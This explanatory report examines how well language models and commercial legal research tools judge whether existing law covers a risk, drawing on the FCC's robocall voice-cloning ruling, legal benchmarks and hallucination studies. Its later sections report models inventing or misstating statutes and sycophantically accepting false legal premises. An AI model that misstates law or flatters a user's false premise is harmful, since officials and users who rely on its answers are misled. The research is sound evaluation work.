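# How reliably language models judge whether existing law already covers a risk

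## What it takes to show that existing law covers a risk

Language models now answer legal questions for governments, companies and researchers. Any proposal to regulate something new raises the question of whether existing law already covers the risk. Officials ask this before they draft a bill, and companies ask it before they launch a product. Researchers put the question to models in bulk, as in an MIT project that maps which AI risks governance documents address. A coverage claim is a statement that some existing law already applies to a given risk, and a gap claim is a statement that none does. To judge how far to trust a model's answer, we first need to know what a correct answer must establish.

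### The argument over existing law

People disagree about whether existing law covers the risks of AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, holds that fraud, discrimination and many other abuses involving AI already fall under generally applicable law, meaning law that was not written for a particular technology but may still apply to it. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokerage firms, issued a notice on AI that added no new duties and pointed firms to existing rules. Courts have used ordinary professional rules to sanction lawyers who filed briefs with citations that an AI system made up. *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a draft overview by the trade group ACT | The App Association, goes through the law risk by risk. For example, an employer whose screening software disproportionately rejects a protected group may be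 liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a model did the underwriting. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues for relying on general law instead of writing a new statute for each technology. These arguments have force, since a law aimed at a harm does not become outdated when the tool changes. But Cato concedes that old rules sometimes fit AI badly and that agencies may stretch them too far.

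In its 2024 response to a House of Lords committee's report on language models, the UK government raised the concern that existing law can leave a risk with the wrong party. According to preliminary findings from a government review, quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' news report *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*, the scope of existing laws and regulators' powers can make it hard to hold AI developers to account for some of the risks their models create. Businesses that use the models may be responsible for faults that arose during training, which they can neither fully understand nor fix. Answering only "yes, liability law applies" would hide this problem. Respondents to an earlier consultation disagreed about who should be liable.

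Court records partly support both sides. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) compares 559 US federal court opinions in disputes involving AI with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Judges mostly applied doctrines that predate AI, as Cato would expect. But disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale made up 8.5% of the recorded incidents and had no clear counterpart among the opinions, while discrimination and unequal performance accounted for about 15% of incidents and under 5% of opinions. These differences are weak evidence of gaps in the law, because the search caught only federal opinions that used particular words in their first ten pages, and recent harms may not have reached a judge yet. It is more telling that many claims could fail before a judge considered the harm, because the plaintiff could not show a concrete injury,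 had signed an arbitration clause, or ran into Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what others post.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 seeks a single national approach to AI but, as the Cato Institute notes, lets states go on enforcing "existing, generally applicable law". Whether a state law counts as generally applicable could therefore decide whether it survives. The Institute for Law & AI reported in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) that it had found no court decisions that did much to clarify the phrase in this setting, and it thought clarity was probably some years off.

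### Five steps

Lawyers need more than the name of a statute to show that existing law covers a risk, though people often offer only that, as in "the Civil Rights Act covers that". Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list the checks a judge makes before applying any rule. The judge must know which country's law governs, which source ranks higher when two conflict, which version was in force when the events happened, and whether a special statute displaces the general one. A coverage claim also depends on the law's wording and enforcement, and it fails if any one of these checks fails.

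1. A provision exists and is in force.
2. It binds this actor in this place.
3. Its words reach this conduct or harm.
4. No exception or overriding law removes it.
5. Someone can enforce it.

Language models can make mistakes at every step, including by citing invented or misstated provisions. An invented provision is a statute, section or rule that does not exist. A misstated provision exists but does not contain what the model cites it for. A reader can catch an invented provision by looking it up, but catching a misstated one requires reading the text, and often the exceptions and later decisions too.

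Enforcement belongs on the list for policy, because a legislator who hears that the law covers a risk will assume that somebody can enforce that law. Some lawyers would leave it off, since conduct can be unlawful even if nobody can sue over it.

### One claim worked through: cloned voices on the telephone

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, nearly 10,000 voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the message from an associate, who made it with AI. On February 8 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, released a ruling on such calls, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The ruling is a clear example of a coverage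 claim. It concludes that a 1991 law, written long before voice cloning, already restricts calls that use AI-generated voices.

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, and the relevant part is section 227(b) of title 47 of the US Code. It bars anyone from starting a call to a home line with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent or an exception applies. A parallel clause protects mobile numbers and emergency lines. The FCC left this text unchanged and issued a declaratory ruling, which an agency uses to state what the law already means. But in a statement reproduced by GCN (2024), a news site for state and local government, the agency said the action "now makes" the use of AI voices in robocalls illegal. A reader of that statement would conclude that a gap in the law closed in February 2024. The ruling itself bases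 coverage on the Act, and a federal court later applied the Act to Kramer's calls, which went out 18 days before the FCC published the ruling.

**The actor and the place.** The ban applies to "any person within the United States", according to a Texas decision quoted by National Law Review (2026), so it is not confined to telemarketers. The harder question was who had "initiated" the calls. Kramer did not dial the numbers himself but hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of an affiliate, Life Corporation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge explained that a person initiates a call by taking the steps needed to place it physically, but may also be liable for what his agents do. Kramer was liable on the second ground.

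Congress did not define "artificial". The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. It could point to a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had said that artificial voices include those "originated by artificial intelligence". It also relied on its earlier ruling that a call counts as prerecorded even when a live operator chooses which clips to play. Twenty-six state attorneys general backed the reading, no commenter opposed it, and the FCC adopted it unanimously.

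That looked settled until June 2025, when the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a case about junk faxes, that federal district courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group, expected lawyers to spend far less time on what the FCC had said and much more on what section 227 means. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges to the AI ruling in particular, because a clone reproduces a real person's voice and a defendant can argue that the voice is not "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), a post on a blog about robocall law, disagrees and tells companies that they still need consent. The FCC's reading seems the better one, since the sound comes from software whomever it resembles, but it now has to be justified by the statute's text. The New Hampshire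 case did little to test that reading, because Kramer's message was a recording and so used a "prerecorded" voice whether or not the voice was also "artificial". The open question matters most for software that talks live with the person who picks up.

**Exceptions and overriding law.** An exception can defeat a claim that the main text of a law seems to support. The Act leaves out emergency calls, and the FCC may exempt others. According to *TCPA Tracker* (2026), a newsletter on the Act, a federal court in California dismissed a woman's suit over artificial-voice calls from a medical group because the calls fell under the emergency exception. The National Law Review reports that the New Hampshire companies argued that political campaign calls to landlines need no consent. All three voters who sued had taken the call on a home landline, but the judge refused to dismiss the case (U.S. District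 Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025).

A later decision can also make part of a claim wrong while the rest remains correct. The FCC's 2024 ruling repeats an agency rule that telemarketers need written consent. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, rejected that rule and held that spoken consent is enough, as Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* explains. A model that accurately quotes the 2024 ruling would now wrongly tell a Texas telemarketer that consent must be in writing.

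**Enforcement.** Help Net Security's *AI-generated voices in robocalls now illegal* reports that the FCC can fine callers and move to block calls, recipients can sue, and state attorneys general can also act. Damages are $500 per violation, which a court may triple if the caller acted knowingly. These powers are harder to use in practice. In the New Hampshire case, the magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters, most of it under state election law. The plaintiffs had also sued under the Voting Rights Act. Courts disagree on whether private people can sue under that act, and the judge assumed they could without deciding the question. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order*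 (2025) reports that Kramer, whom a jury had acquitted of the criminal charges, refuses to pay the $22,500. He has not paid the FCC's $6 million fine either. That fine, by far the largest penalty, was for displaying someone else's telephone number in violation of the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not for the cloned voice.

So the claim holds, with one step open to challenge, but only for the risk of cloned-voice calls to people who have not agreed to them. Slightly different risks can fall outside the provision. It requires the consent of the person called, so it does not protect the person whose voice the software copied. It also does not cover every way of delivering a cloned voice by telephone. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a text message carrying a video, which the recipient must press play to hear, does not start a call with a prerecorded voice, according to Troutman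 Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026). In a later notice under the same title, the FCC itself proposed going further than the Act, with a definition of AI-generated calls and new disclosure duties for the people who make them.

### Gaps and disputes

One provision that passes all five steps establishes coverage. A gap claim is true only if every provision fails at least one step, and nobody can know that without a complete search. In the United States, that means searching federal statutes and regulations, the laws of fifty states, city ordinances and the judge-made law of negligence, fraud and privacy. Searching for the obvious words is not enough. Someone who searched in 2023 for federal statutes that mention voice cloning would have missed the 1991 Act, which Congress wrote about machines that played tapes and synthetic speech. Generally applicable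 law is useful because it does not name the technology, but this also makes it hard to find.

A lawyer can check a claim that existing law covers a risk by reading the cited provision and working through the steps that connect it to the risk, which may take an afternoon. A claim that no law covers the risk has no provision to check, so the only evidence for it is a record of where someone looked. A model that answers "no federal law addresses this" from memory has not produced such a record.

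For many questions, neither "covered" nor "gap" is the right answer, because lawyers disagree about what a provision means. The Ninth Circuit held in the January 2026 case that text messages are "calls" under the 1991 Act. In July the Seventh Circuit held that they are not "telephone calls" for the purpose of private suits over the do-not-call rules, which are in another part of the same section. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the July decision is binding only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, that state laws may still give recipients a remedy, and that other appeals courts could disagree. Statutes plainly address unwanted messages, so it would be wrong to call this a gap, but a flat "covered" would mislead a consumer in Illinois. Similarly, after pages of statutes that apply, ACT's list describes how copyright law applies to training AI models as "still unsettled", both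 on whether training counts as copying and on whether fair use would then permit it.

Linna and Linna note that courts must deliver a judgment even where the law is unclear or has a gap, so they eventually decide whether the law covers a disputed risk. Until then, the accurate answer to "does existing law cover this?" is that coverage is contested, along with the competing readings and the places where each one holds. The answer also needs a date. An answer about do-not-call texts that was defensible at the start of July 2026 was wrong in three states by the end of the month.

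### Two directions of error

A model can overclaim coverage, which means saying that a law or document deals with a risk when it does not. Inventing a provision does this almost by definition. A model can also miss coverage by failing to find or recognise a law that does apply, as happens when its search is incomplete.

If a ministry is wrongly told that fraud law already covers a harm, it will probably drop its bill, and the people harmed will learn that they aren't covered when their claims fail. Nobody else has much reason to check, because a bill that is never introduced attracts no scrutiny. If the ministry is wrongly told that no existing law applies, legislators may pass a statute on something already unlawful. Companies then have two sets of duties, and courts have to work out whether the new law narrowed the old one. This second mistake is more likely to be caught early, since industry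 lobbyists and opposing lawmakers are keen to point out that a bill repeats existing law. Which mistake does more harm depends on the risk.

Researchers who test systems on yes-or-no questions usually report precision and recall, because a single accuracy score doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. Both compare the system's answers with reference answers, normally written by human experts. Precision is the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the system finds. When the question is whether a law covers a risk, low precision means that many of the system's claims of coverage are wrong, and low recall means that it misses much of the coverage that exists.

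Precision depends on something outside the model, namely how many of the risks are really covered. Let *c* be that share, *r* the model's recall, and *f* the rate at which it wrongly says "yes" to risks that no law covers. Then

precision = (*c* × *r*) / (*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

Precision is the number of correct "yes" answers divided by the number of all "yes" answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing law covers 30% of the risks on a list, and the model says "yes" to 90% of those and to 40% of the rest. Correct "yes" answers then make up 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 of the list, and wrong ones make up 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. Precision is 0.27 / 0.55, or 49%, so about half of the model's "yes" answers are wrong even though it recognises 90% of the covered risks.

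Its "no" answers look much better. It answers "no" for 45% of the list and is right in 42 of those 45 cases, or 93%. Now suppose, again with an invented figure, that existing law covers 80% of the risks, as Cato or ACT might expect. With the same model, precision rises to 90%, but only 60% of the "no" answers are correct, so those are now the unreliable ones. Anyone who relies on the model's answers therefore needs a rough idea beforehand of how much the law covers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

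Disputed legal questions also complicate scoring. If the experts who write the reference answers must choose yes or no on whether a text message is a call, a model can lose a mark for agreeing with one appeals court over another. Some answers scored as overclaiming will then be defensible readings of the law, and some scored as correct will be guesses on questions that no court has finally answered.

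## What legal examinations and benchmarks show

Researchers test the legal ability of language models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and with examinations written for human lawyers. These tests measure some of the skills needed to judge whether existing law covers a risk, such as stating a rule and applying it to facts, and current models score highly on some of those skills. But nobody designed the tests to measure whether a model can make that judgment correctly.

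### LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks, assembled with the help of lawyers and law professors, who contributed questions they thought useful or interesting. The tasks fall into six types, four of which follow the order in which American lawyers learn to analyse a case: issue, rule, application, conclusion.

- Issue-spotting: the model reads a post from a legal advice forum and says whether it raises, for example, a question about welfare benefits.
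- Rule-recall: the model states a rule from memory, such as the four requirements for a class action in US federal courts.
- Rule-conclusion: the prompt supplies a rule and some facts, and the model gives the legal outcome.
- Rule-application: the model explains how the rule leads to that outcome, and a person with legal training marks the explanation.
- Interpretation: the model reads a passage, usually from a contract, and says what it provides.
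- Rhetorical understanding: the model identifies what a piece of legal writing does, such as whether a sentence in a judgment defines a term.

In one rule-conclusion item, Alice agrees to sell her bike to Bob for $50. The model must determine whether the contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of commercial rules that US states have enacted, or under the common law. The prompt includes the rule that the UCC governs sales of goods (movable tangible things), while the common law governs real estate and services. The answer is the UCC, because a bike is a good. The model can answer without recalling that the UCC exists, finding the right article or checking which state's version applies.

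GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 study, averaged 89.9% on rule-conclusion tasks, where the prompt supplies the rule. It averaged 59.2% on rule-recall tasks, where the model has to supply the rule itself. This was its lowest average on any task type. The comparison is rough because there are only five rule-recall tasks and the questions differ in difficulty.

Models could also reach the right outcome for a wrong reason. One question was whether a federal court could hear a $34,000 malpractice claim by Sophia, from Nebraska, against Ava, from Washington. An older model, GPT-3.5, correctly said no because the sum was below $75,000, but it also said the two women did not count as being from different states. On the Telemarketing Sales Rule, a federal regulation on deceptive sales calls, models sometimes cited the ban on misrepresentation when the seller's offence was failing to make a required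 disclosure. A grader who checked only the outcome would miss these misstatements of law.

Most of LegalBench is about private documents, mainly contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. Interpretation accounts for 118 of the tasks and, by the count in *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on training language models, for 59,611 of the 89,485 questions. Only three tasks use statutory text. A score averaged over tasks or questions therefore mainly measures how well a model reads commercial documents.

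### Current scores and saturation

The testing company Vals AI ranks new models by their scores on LegalBench. In its ranking of October 13, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). The fiftieth model scored 83.76%. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.21%, about six points below the top score almost two years later.

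LegalBench is close to saturated as a way to compare strong models, and some of the remaining errors may not be errors. Vals AI describes an item that asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set out notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the notice that starts a lawsuit. A model that chose Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, was marked wrong, although Vals AI acknowledges that both rules deal with notice.

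Models may also score well partly because they have memorized the questions, most of which have been online since 2023 or earlier. In *There is no free benchmark*, published in July 2026, Guha, Zhang and colleagues warn that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. They also describe a vendor, Paxton AI, that advertised accuracy above 94% on a test of whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that only look at which words occur do almost perfectly on that task.

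### Questions without the law attached

Vals AI has since built a harder test in which the model must find the law itself (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Research Bench*). Fifteen practising attorneys wrote its 413 questions on US law. Each question comes with a reference answer, a list of sources and a checklist, averaging nine items, of what a correct answer must contain. The model can search the web and a database of court opinions, open and store documents, and take up to three hours. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies the whole checklist and its cited sources are genuine.

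The researchers tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. With partial credit it earned 85.4% of the marks, so many of its failed answers were mostly right. Across all the models, though, answers lacked at least one of the most heavily weighted checklist items on 29.5% of questions. In another 4.3% of runs, the answer satisfied the checklist but cited a web address that was invalid or did not lead to the claimed authority.

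Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7% without search tools. Every model did worse without tools than the weakest model did with them. Part of the drop may come from the source check, since a model without tools must recall web addresses from memory. But Claude's partial-credit score also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%, which suggests that its account of the law got worse.

Newer models do better. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* ranking of November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with only 55.77%, or 116 of the 208 questions that the company keeps private for ranking. Three other models were one question behind. Scores varied widely by subject, with models averaging 48.8% on health law and 15.9% on family law.

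LegalBench scores are a poor guide to these results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fifth on LegalBench with 87.40% but got 20.67% of the research questions fully right. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks 53rd on LegalBench but got 43.75% right in the same November ranking.

### The Polish appeal chamber examination

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam tests both knowledge of the law and the ability to apply it. Human candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in the field. They answer fifty multiple-choice questions, write a judgment on a set of facts in 120 minutes, and attend an interview, which the researchers left out.

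The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. The team ran them after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits and without seeing the questions beforehand. Unlike the humans, the models had a search system that covered the Public Procurement Law, commentary on it and past rulings. The official examiners marked the results.

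On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, largely because access limits let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions in time. The examiners had expected more than 90%, because they thought a person with the statutes at hand would get every question right.

No model passed the written part, which had a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 argued about a problem the case did not raise. Claude's ruling was largely correct, but its reasons were not.

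The researchers report that GPT-4.1 scored over 97% on extracting formal facts, such as the date of an appeal or the fee paid, while the models' accuracy on substantive analysis was below 40%. The two figures are not directly comparable. The first comes from 101 earlier cases, in which each answer was a date, a number, or a yes or no. The second comes from the examiners' marks on a single case, where GPT-4.1 earned 30 of the 90 points for substance, Claude 23 and Bielik 5. The examiners also knew that AI had written the papers, although they said this did not affect their marks. The gap is probably real, but one case is not enough to show how large it is.

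The study is also dated. The team tested nothing newer than these three models and suggested GPT-5 pro for later work. Some evidence suggests that the pattern has lasted. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks in Chinese law, most strong models scored higher on judicial examination questions than on legal consultation, where they had to work out what the user wanted and organise the facts.

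The Polish team also asked another model, GPT-4o, to mark the written papers, and gave it the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

| Model | Examiners' mark (of 100) | GPT-4o's mark (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave each paper 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, while the examiners had given each paper zero. It also barely distinguished the worst paper from the other two.

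A model may still be able to grade some legal work. Legal Research Bench uses a newer model, GPT-5.4, to decide whether an answer satisfies each item on a checklist. Drozdov and colleagues compared its decisions with those of three attorneys on 341 items. It agreed with the attorneys' majority decision 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys' own rate of agreement was 83.4%. Judging a narrow yes-or-no item is easier than awarding up to 30 points for the use of law in general, and the newer model may also be better. A model's grades need to be checked against experts' grades before anyone relies on them.

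### What the tests leave out

Each of the five steps of a coverage claim has some counterpart in these benchmarks, but usually in an easier form.

| Step | Closest task | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The provision exists and is in force | Rule-recall; research questions on whether a rule is still good law | Most LegalBench prompts supply the law or the document |
| It binds this actor in this place | Questions on citizenship rules in different countries | The question names the country |
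| Its words reach the conduct | Telemarketing and tax code tasks | Questions on which lawyers reasonably disagree |
| No exception or overriding law removes it | Naming the exceptions that apply when one company buys another's assets | Exceptions in laws that the question does not mention |
| Someone can enforce it | Whether a statute lets private people sue | Whether a suit would succeed in practice |

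Language models have trouble judging from memory whether a provision is still in force. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark based on legal practice, found that OpenAI's GPT models tended to cite repealed or outdated statutes, and suggested that old training data was the cause. Search tools seem to help. On Legal Research Bench, models got 27.3% of the questions that depend on whether a rule still holds fully correct, close to the 28.4% for all questions. The figure fell to 20.7% for questions that require reconciling conflicting authorities, and every model did worse on these than on other questions. The dispute over whether text messages are "calls" is a question of this kind.

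Models can misapply exceptions even when they have the full text. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules in which one exception overrides another, including an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. In the other seven it rejected applicants who qualified, and it repeated the mistake in all 70 further attempts on those cases. When the researchers rewrote the instructions, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants. By April most of the original errors had disappeared under the same model name. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival system, so they had a reason to look for failures. Still, their results show how an instruction meant to reduce missed coverage could lead a model to find coverage that doesn't exist.

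None of these tests requires a complete search of a body of law. Legal Research Bench comes closest because the model must find its own sources, but the attorneys' lists average about six sources per question. A model can pass without establishing that no other federal or state law is relevant.

The tests also don't establish whether a model can correctly conclude that no law applies. When the right answer in LegalBench is "no", it is usually because the supplied passage lacks something, such as a right to inspect the other party's accounts. In one published research question, a haulage company in Virginia wants to stop paying rent on defective trailers. Vals AI reproduces an answer that says the company must keep paying, because the state's commercial code makes its promise to pay irrevocable once it has accepted the trailers. That "no" rests on a provision that a reader can look up, but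 a claim that no law applies has no such provision behind it.

The scores also don't show which way a model tends to err. LegalBench uses balanced accuracy for its classification tasks, the average of a model's accuracy on each possible answer, so a model that answers "yes" too often can score the same as one that answers "no" too often. All-or-nothing grading doesn't distinguish overlooking a statute from misreading one. Neither score gives the rate of wrong "yes" answers needed for the precision formula.

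### Two readings of a high score

High scores may reflect real legal skill. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a blind study from October 2025 in which AI products answered the same research questions more accurately than lawyers. The lawyers did better on complex questions that involved several jurisdictions. The best score on Legal Research Bench rose from 42.9% to 55.77% within months, which also suggests real skill, since those models had to find the law themselves.

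The other reading is that models do well when the relevant text comes with the question. Two results support this: GPT-4 was better at applying a supplied rule than recalling one, and Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse without search tools. But in the Polish study, access to the text was not enough. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both score about 83% on LegalBench, could search the statute during the examination, yet they earned no points for their use of legal provisions. They also had to identify the relevant provisions and connect them to the facts.

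Which benchmark is more relevant depends on what an official asks. If the official pastes in a statute and asks whether it covers a certain practice, the LegalBench results are somewhat reassuring, though little of that evidence concerns statutes. If the official asks whether any US law covers the practice, the task is closer to Legal Research Bench, where the best model gives a fully correct answer just over half the time.

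## How often legal research tools misstate the law

An answer can fail Legal Research Bench because it leaves something out, even when everything in it is true. False statements of law are a separate problem. Researchers call them hallucinations, a term for any false statement that a model presents as fact. They became notorious in 2023, when a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A group at Stanford and Yale then measured how often general models and commercial legal tools hallucinate about the law.

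### Invented, misstated and outdated law

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests comparing GPT-4 with commercial legal research tools. GPT-4 supported one answer with an invented statutory provision, and two of the commercial tools misstated real provisions. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI said that Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(2), which lets courts hear a dying person's statement, could in theory apply in any case, but the rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI said that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 robocall law, sends all private suits to state courts, although the Supreme Court held in 2012 that federal courts can hear them too.

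Outdated law is law that a legislature has repealed or a court has struck down. Lexis+ AI said that unauthorised camping on state land is a misdemeanour in Missouri, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case. The statute and the case are both real, so only someone who reads the decision will notice the error.

Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research made the opposite error when it reported that a federal appeals court had found a section of the federal criminal code unconstitutional. The court had rejected that argument. A ministry that relied on this answer would miss coverage that exists, whereas the Missouri answer would lead it to overstate coverage.

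### How models produce them

A language model without a search tool writes by choosing likely next words, so it can cite a section number that fits the pattern of a statute even if the section doesn't exist. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law governs various matters. When a correct article existed but a model cited the wrong one, 40% of those citations were within three articles of the correct one. The models also cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times in answers to unrelated questions. They had apparently learned the general layout of the law but not what each article says.

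Outdated answers probably arise because years of commentary describe an old rule and much less text describes its replacement. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 got every case right on long-settled topics such as offer and acceptance. On ten cases about a remedies statute that India amended in 2018 and later developments, GPT-5.2 got seven right and Meta AI got five. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the errors followed the older law.

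Models can also misread a text they are given. Judicial opinions repeat the losing side's arguments and the parties' statements, and a sentence taken out of context can look like the court's own view. One answer from Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the opinion was only describing an announcement by the company that runs the game.

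### General models and questions with a false premise

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of how often language models misstate the law. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts and put more than 800,000 questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which had search tools. Nine of the fourteen question types had answers in existing databases, such as which court decided a case or whether it affirmed the decision below. For the other five, such as a case's central holding, they asked the same question twice and counted contradictions. Counting contradictions gives only a minimum error rate, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

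On the questions with known answers, GPT-4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did worse on trial courts than on the Supreme Court, and worse on little-cited Supreme Court cases than on famous ones. These rates describe old models recalling randomly chosen cases, many of them obscure, and a lawyer would look up most of the answers. They are little evidence of how well models handle statutes. The same study's test of false premises is more relevant to claims about whether a law covers a risk.

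Dahl and colleagues tested the models on questions with false premises, asking them to describe dissents by judges who had not dissented and to give the year in which the Supreme Court overruled cases that it has never overruled. On Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false dissent 69% of the time and the false overruling 53% of the time. PaLM 2 accepted each almost every time.

Llama 2 almost never accepted a false premise, but often only because it denied that the case or judge existed. When the prompt included some sample questions and answers, it was wrong every time it was asked whether a real case existed. A model that rejects everything will never wrongly say that existing law covers a risk, but it will also fail to identify any law that does.

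The question "Which section of this act bans X?" also assumes that some section does. A model can answer with any section number without challenging that assumption, but to answer "none" it must contradict the user. Models tend to agree with users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. An official who words the question this way assumes that the law covers X, which is what they need to find out.

An arithmetic experiment suggests why models might accept a false premise about the law. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added an unsupported statement to school word problems. If the statement supplied a price that a model could calculate with, models tended to use it. If it supplied only a useless detail, such as where someone was born, the same model could point out that information was missing. The researchers acknowledge that calculating from a price the user has stated is reasonable.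 But the premise that a section of law exists plays the same role as the price, because accepting it makes the question answerable.

Alrajeh's test comes closest to the official's question. It included 18 questions about the Saudi statute and 18 about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that asked for an article that does not exist. For example, one asked which Saudi article gives people the right to move their data to another provider, a right found in the GDPR but not in the Saudi statute. The prompt let the models reply that there was no such article or that they were unsure. They did so on 89% of these questions for the GDPR but only 50% for the Saudi law, and almost all their other answers about the Saudi law cited an article.

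The models cited an article most often, in six of nine answers, when asked about deadlines that appear only in the regulations under the Saudi law. In those cases a rule exists, but not in the document the model cited. Asking in Arabic or English made little difference. The evidence is thin, because Alrajeh used free models without search and usage limits cut the planned 720 answers to 372. Still, the gap in results between the Saudi law and the GDPR is large, and officials often need to ask about statutes less famous than the GDPR.

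The rate at which models accept false premises about the law varies a great deal between tests. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which included 51 misleading questions on Islamic law, GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted 18% to 25% of the false premises, and the smaller GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. The three models Alrajeh tested, which included GPT-OSS-120B, accepted 19% when asked to confirm that a wrongly numbered article governed some subject, and confirmed correct article numbers only 58% of the time. Neutral wording would remove the false premise but would not fix the gaps in a model's knowledge of the statute.

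### The commercial tools in 2024

Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as the solution to these errors. The system searches a collection of legal texts, then gives the question and the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from those passages. Magesh and colleagues tested three such products: Lexis+ AI and two sold by Thomson Reuters, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

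The team wrote or collected 202 questions and publicly registered them before running any test, so that nobody could later choose the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Seventy concerned disagreements between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 had false premises. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

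An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals and correct statements without a citation counted as incomplete. The last column of the table shows the share of hallucinations after excluding incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
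| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | just over 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often gave no usable answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not statutes and cases. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for a false statement. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but GPT-4 had no search tool and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably encouraged it to guess.

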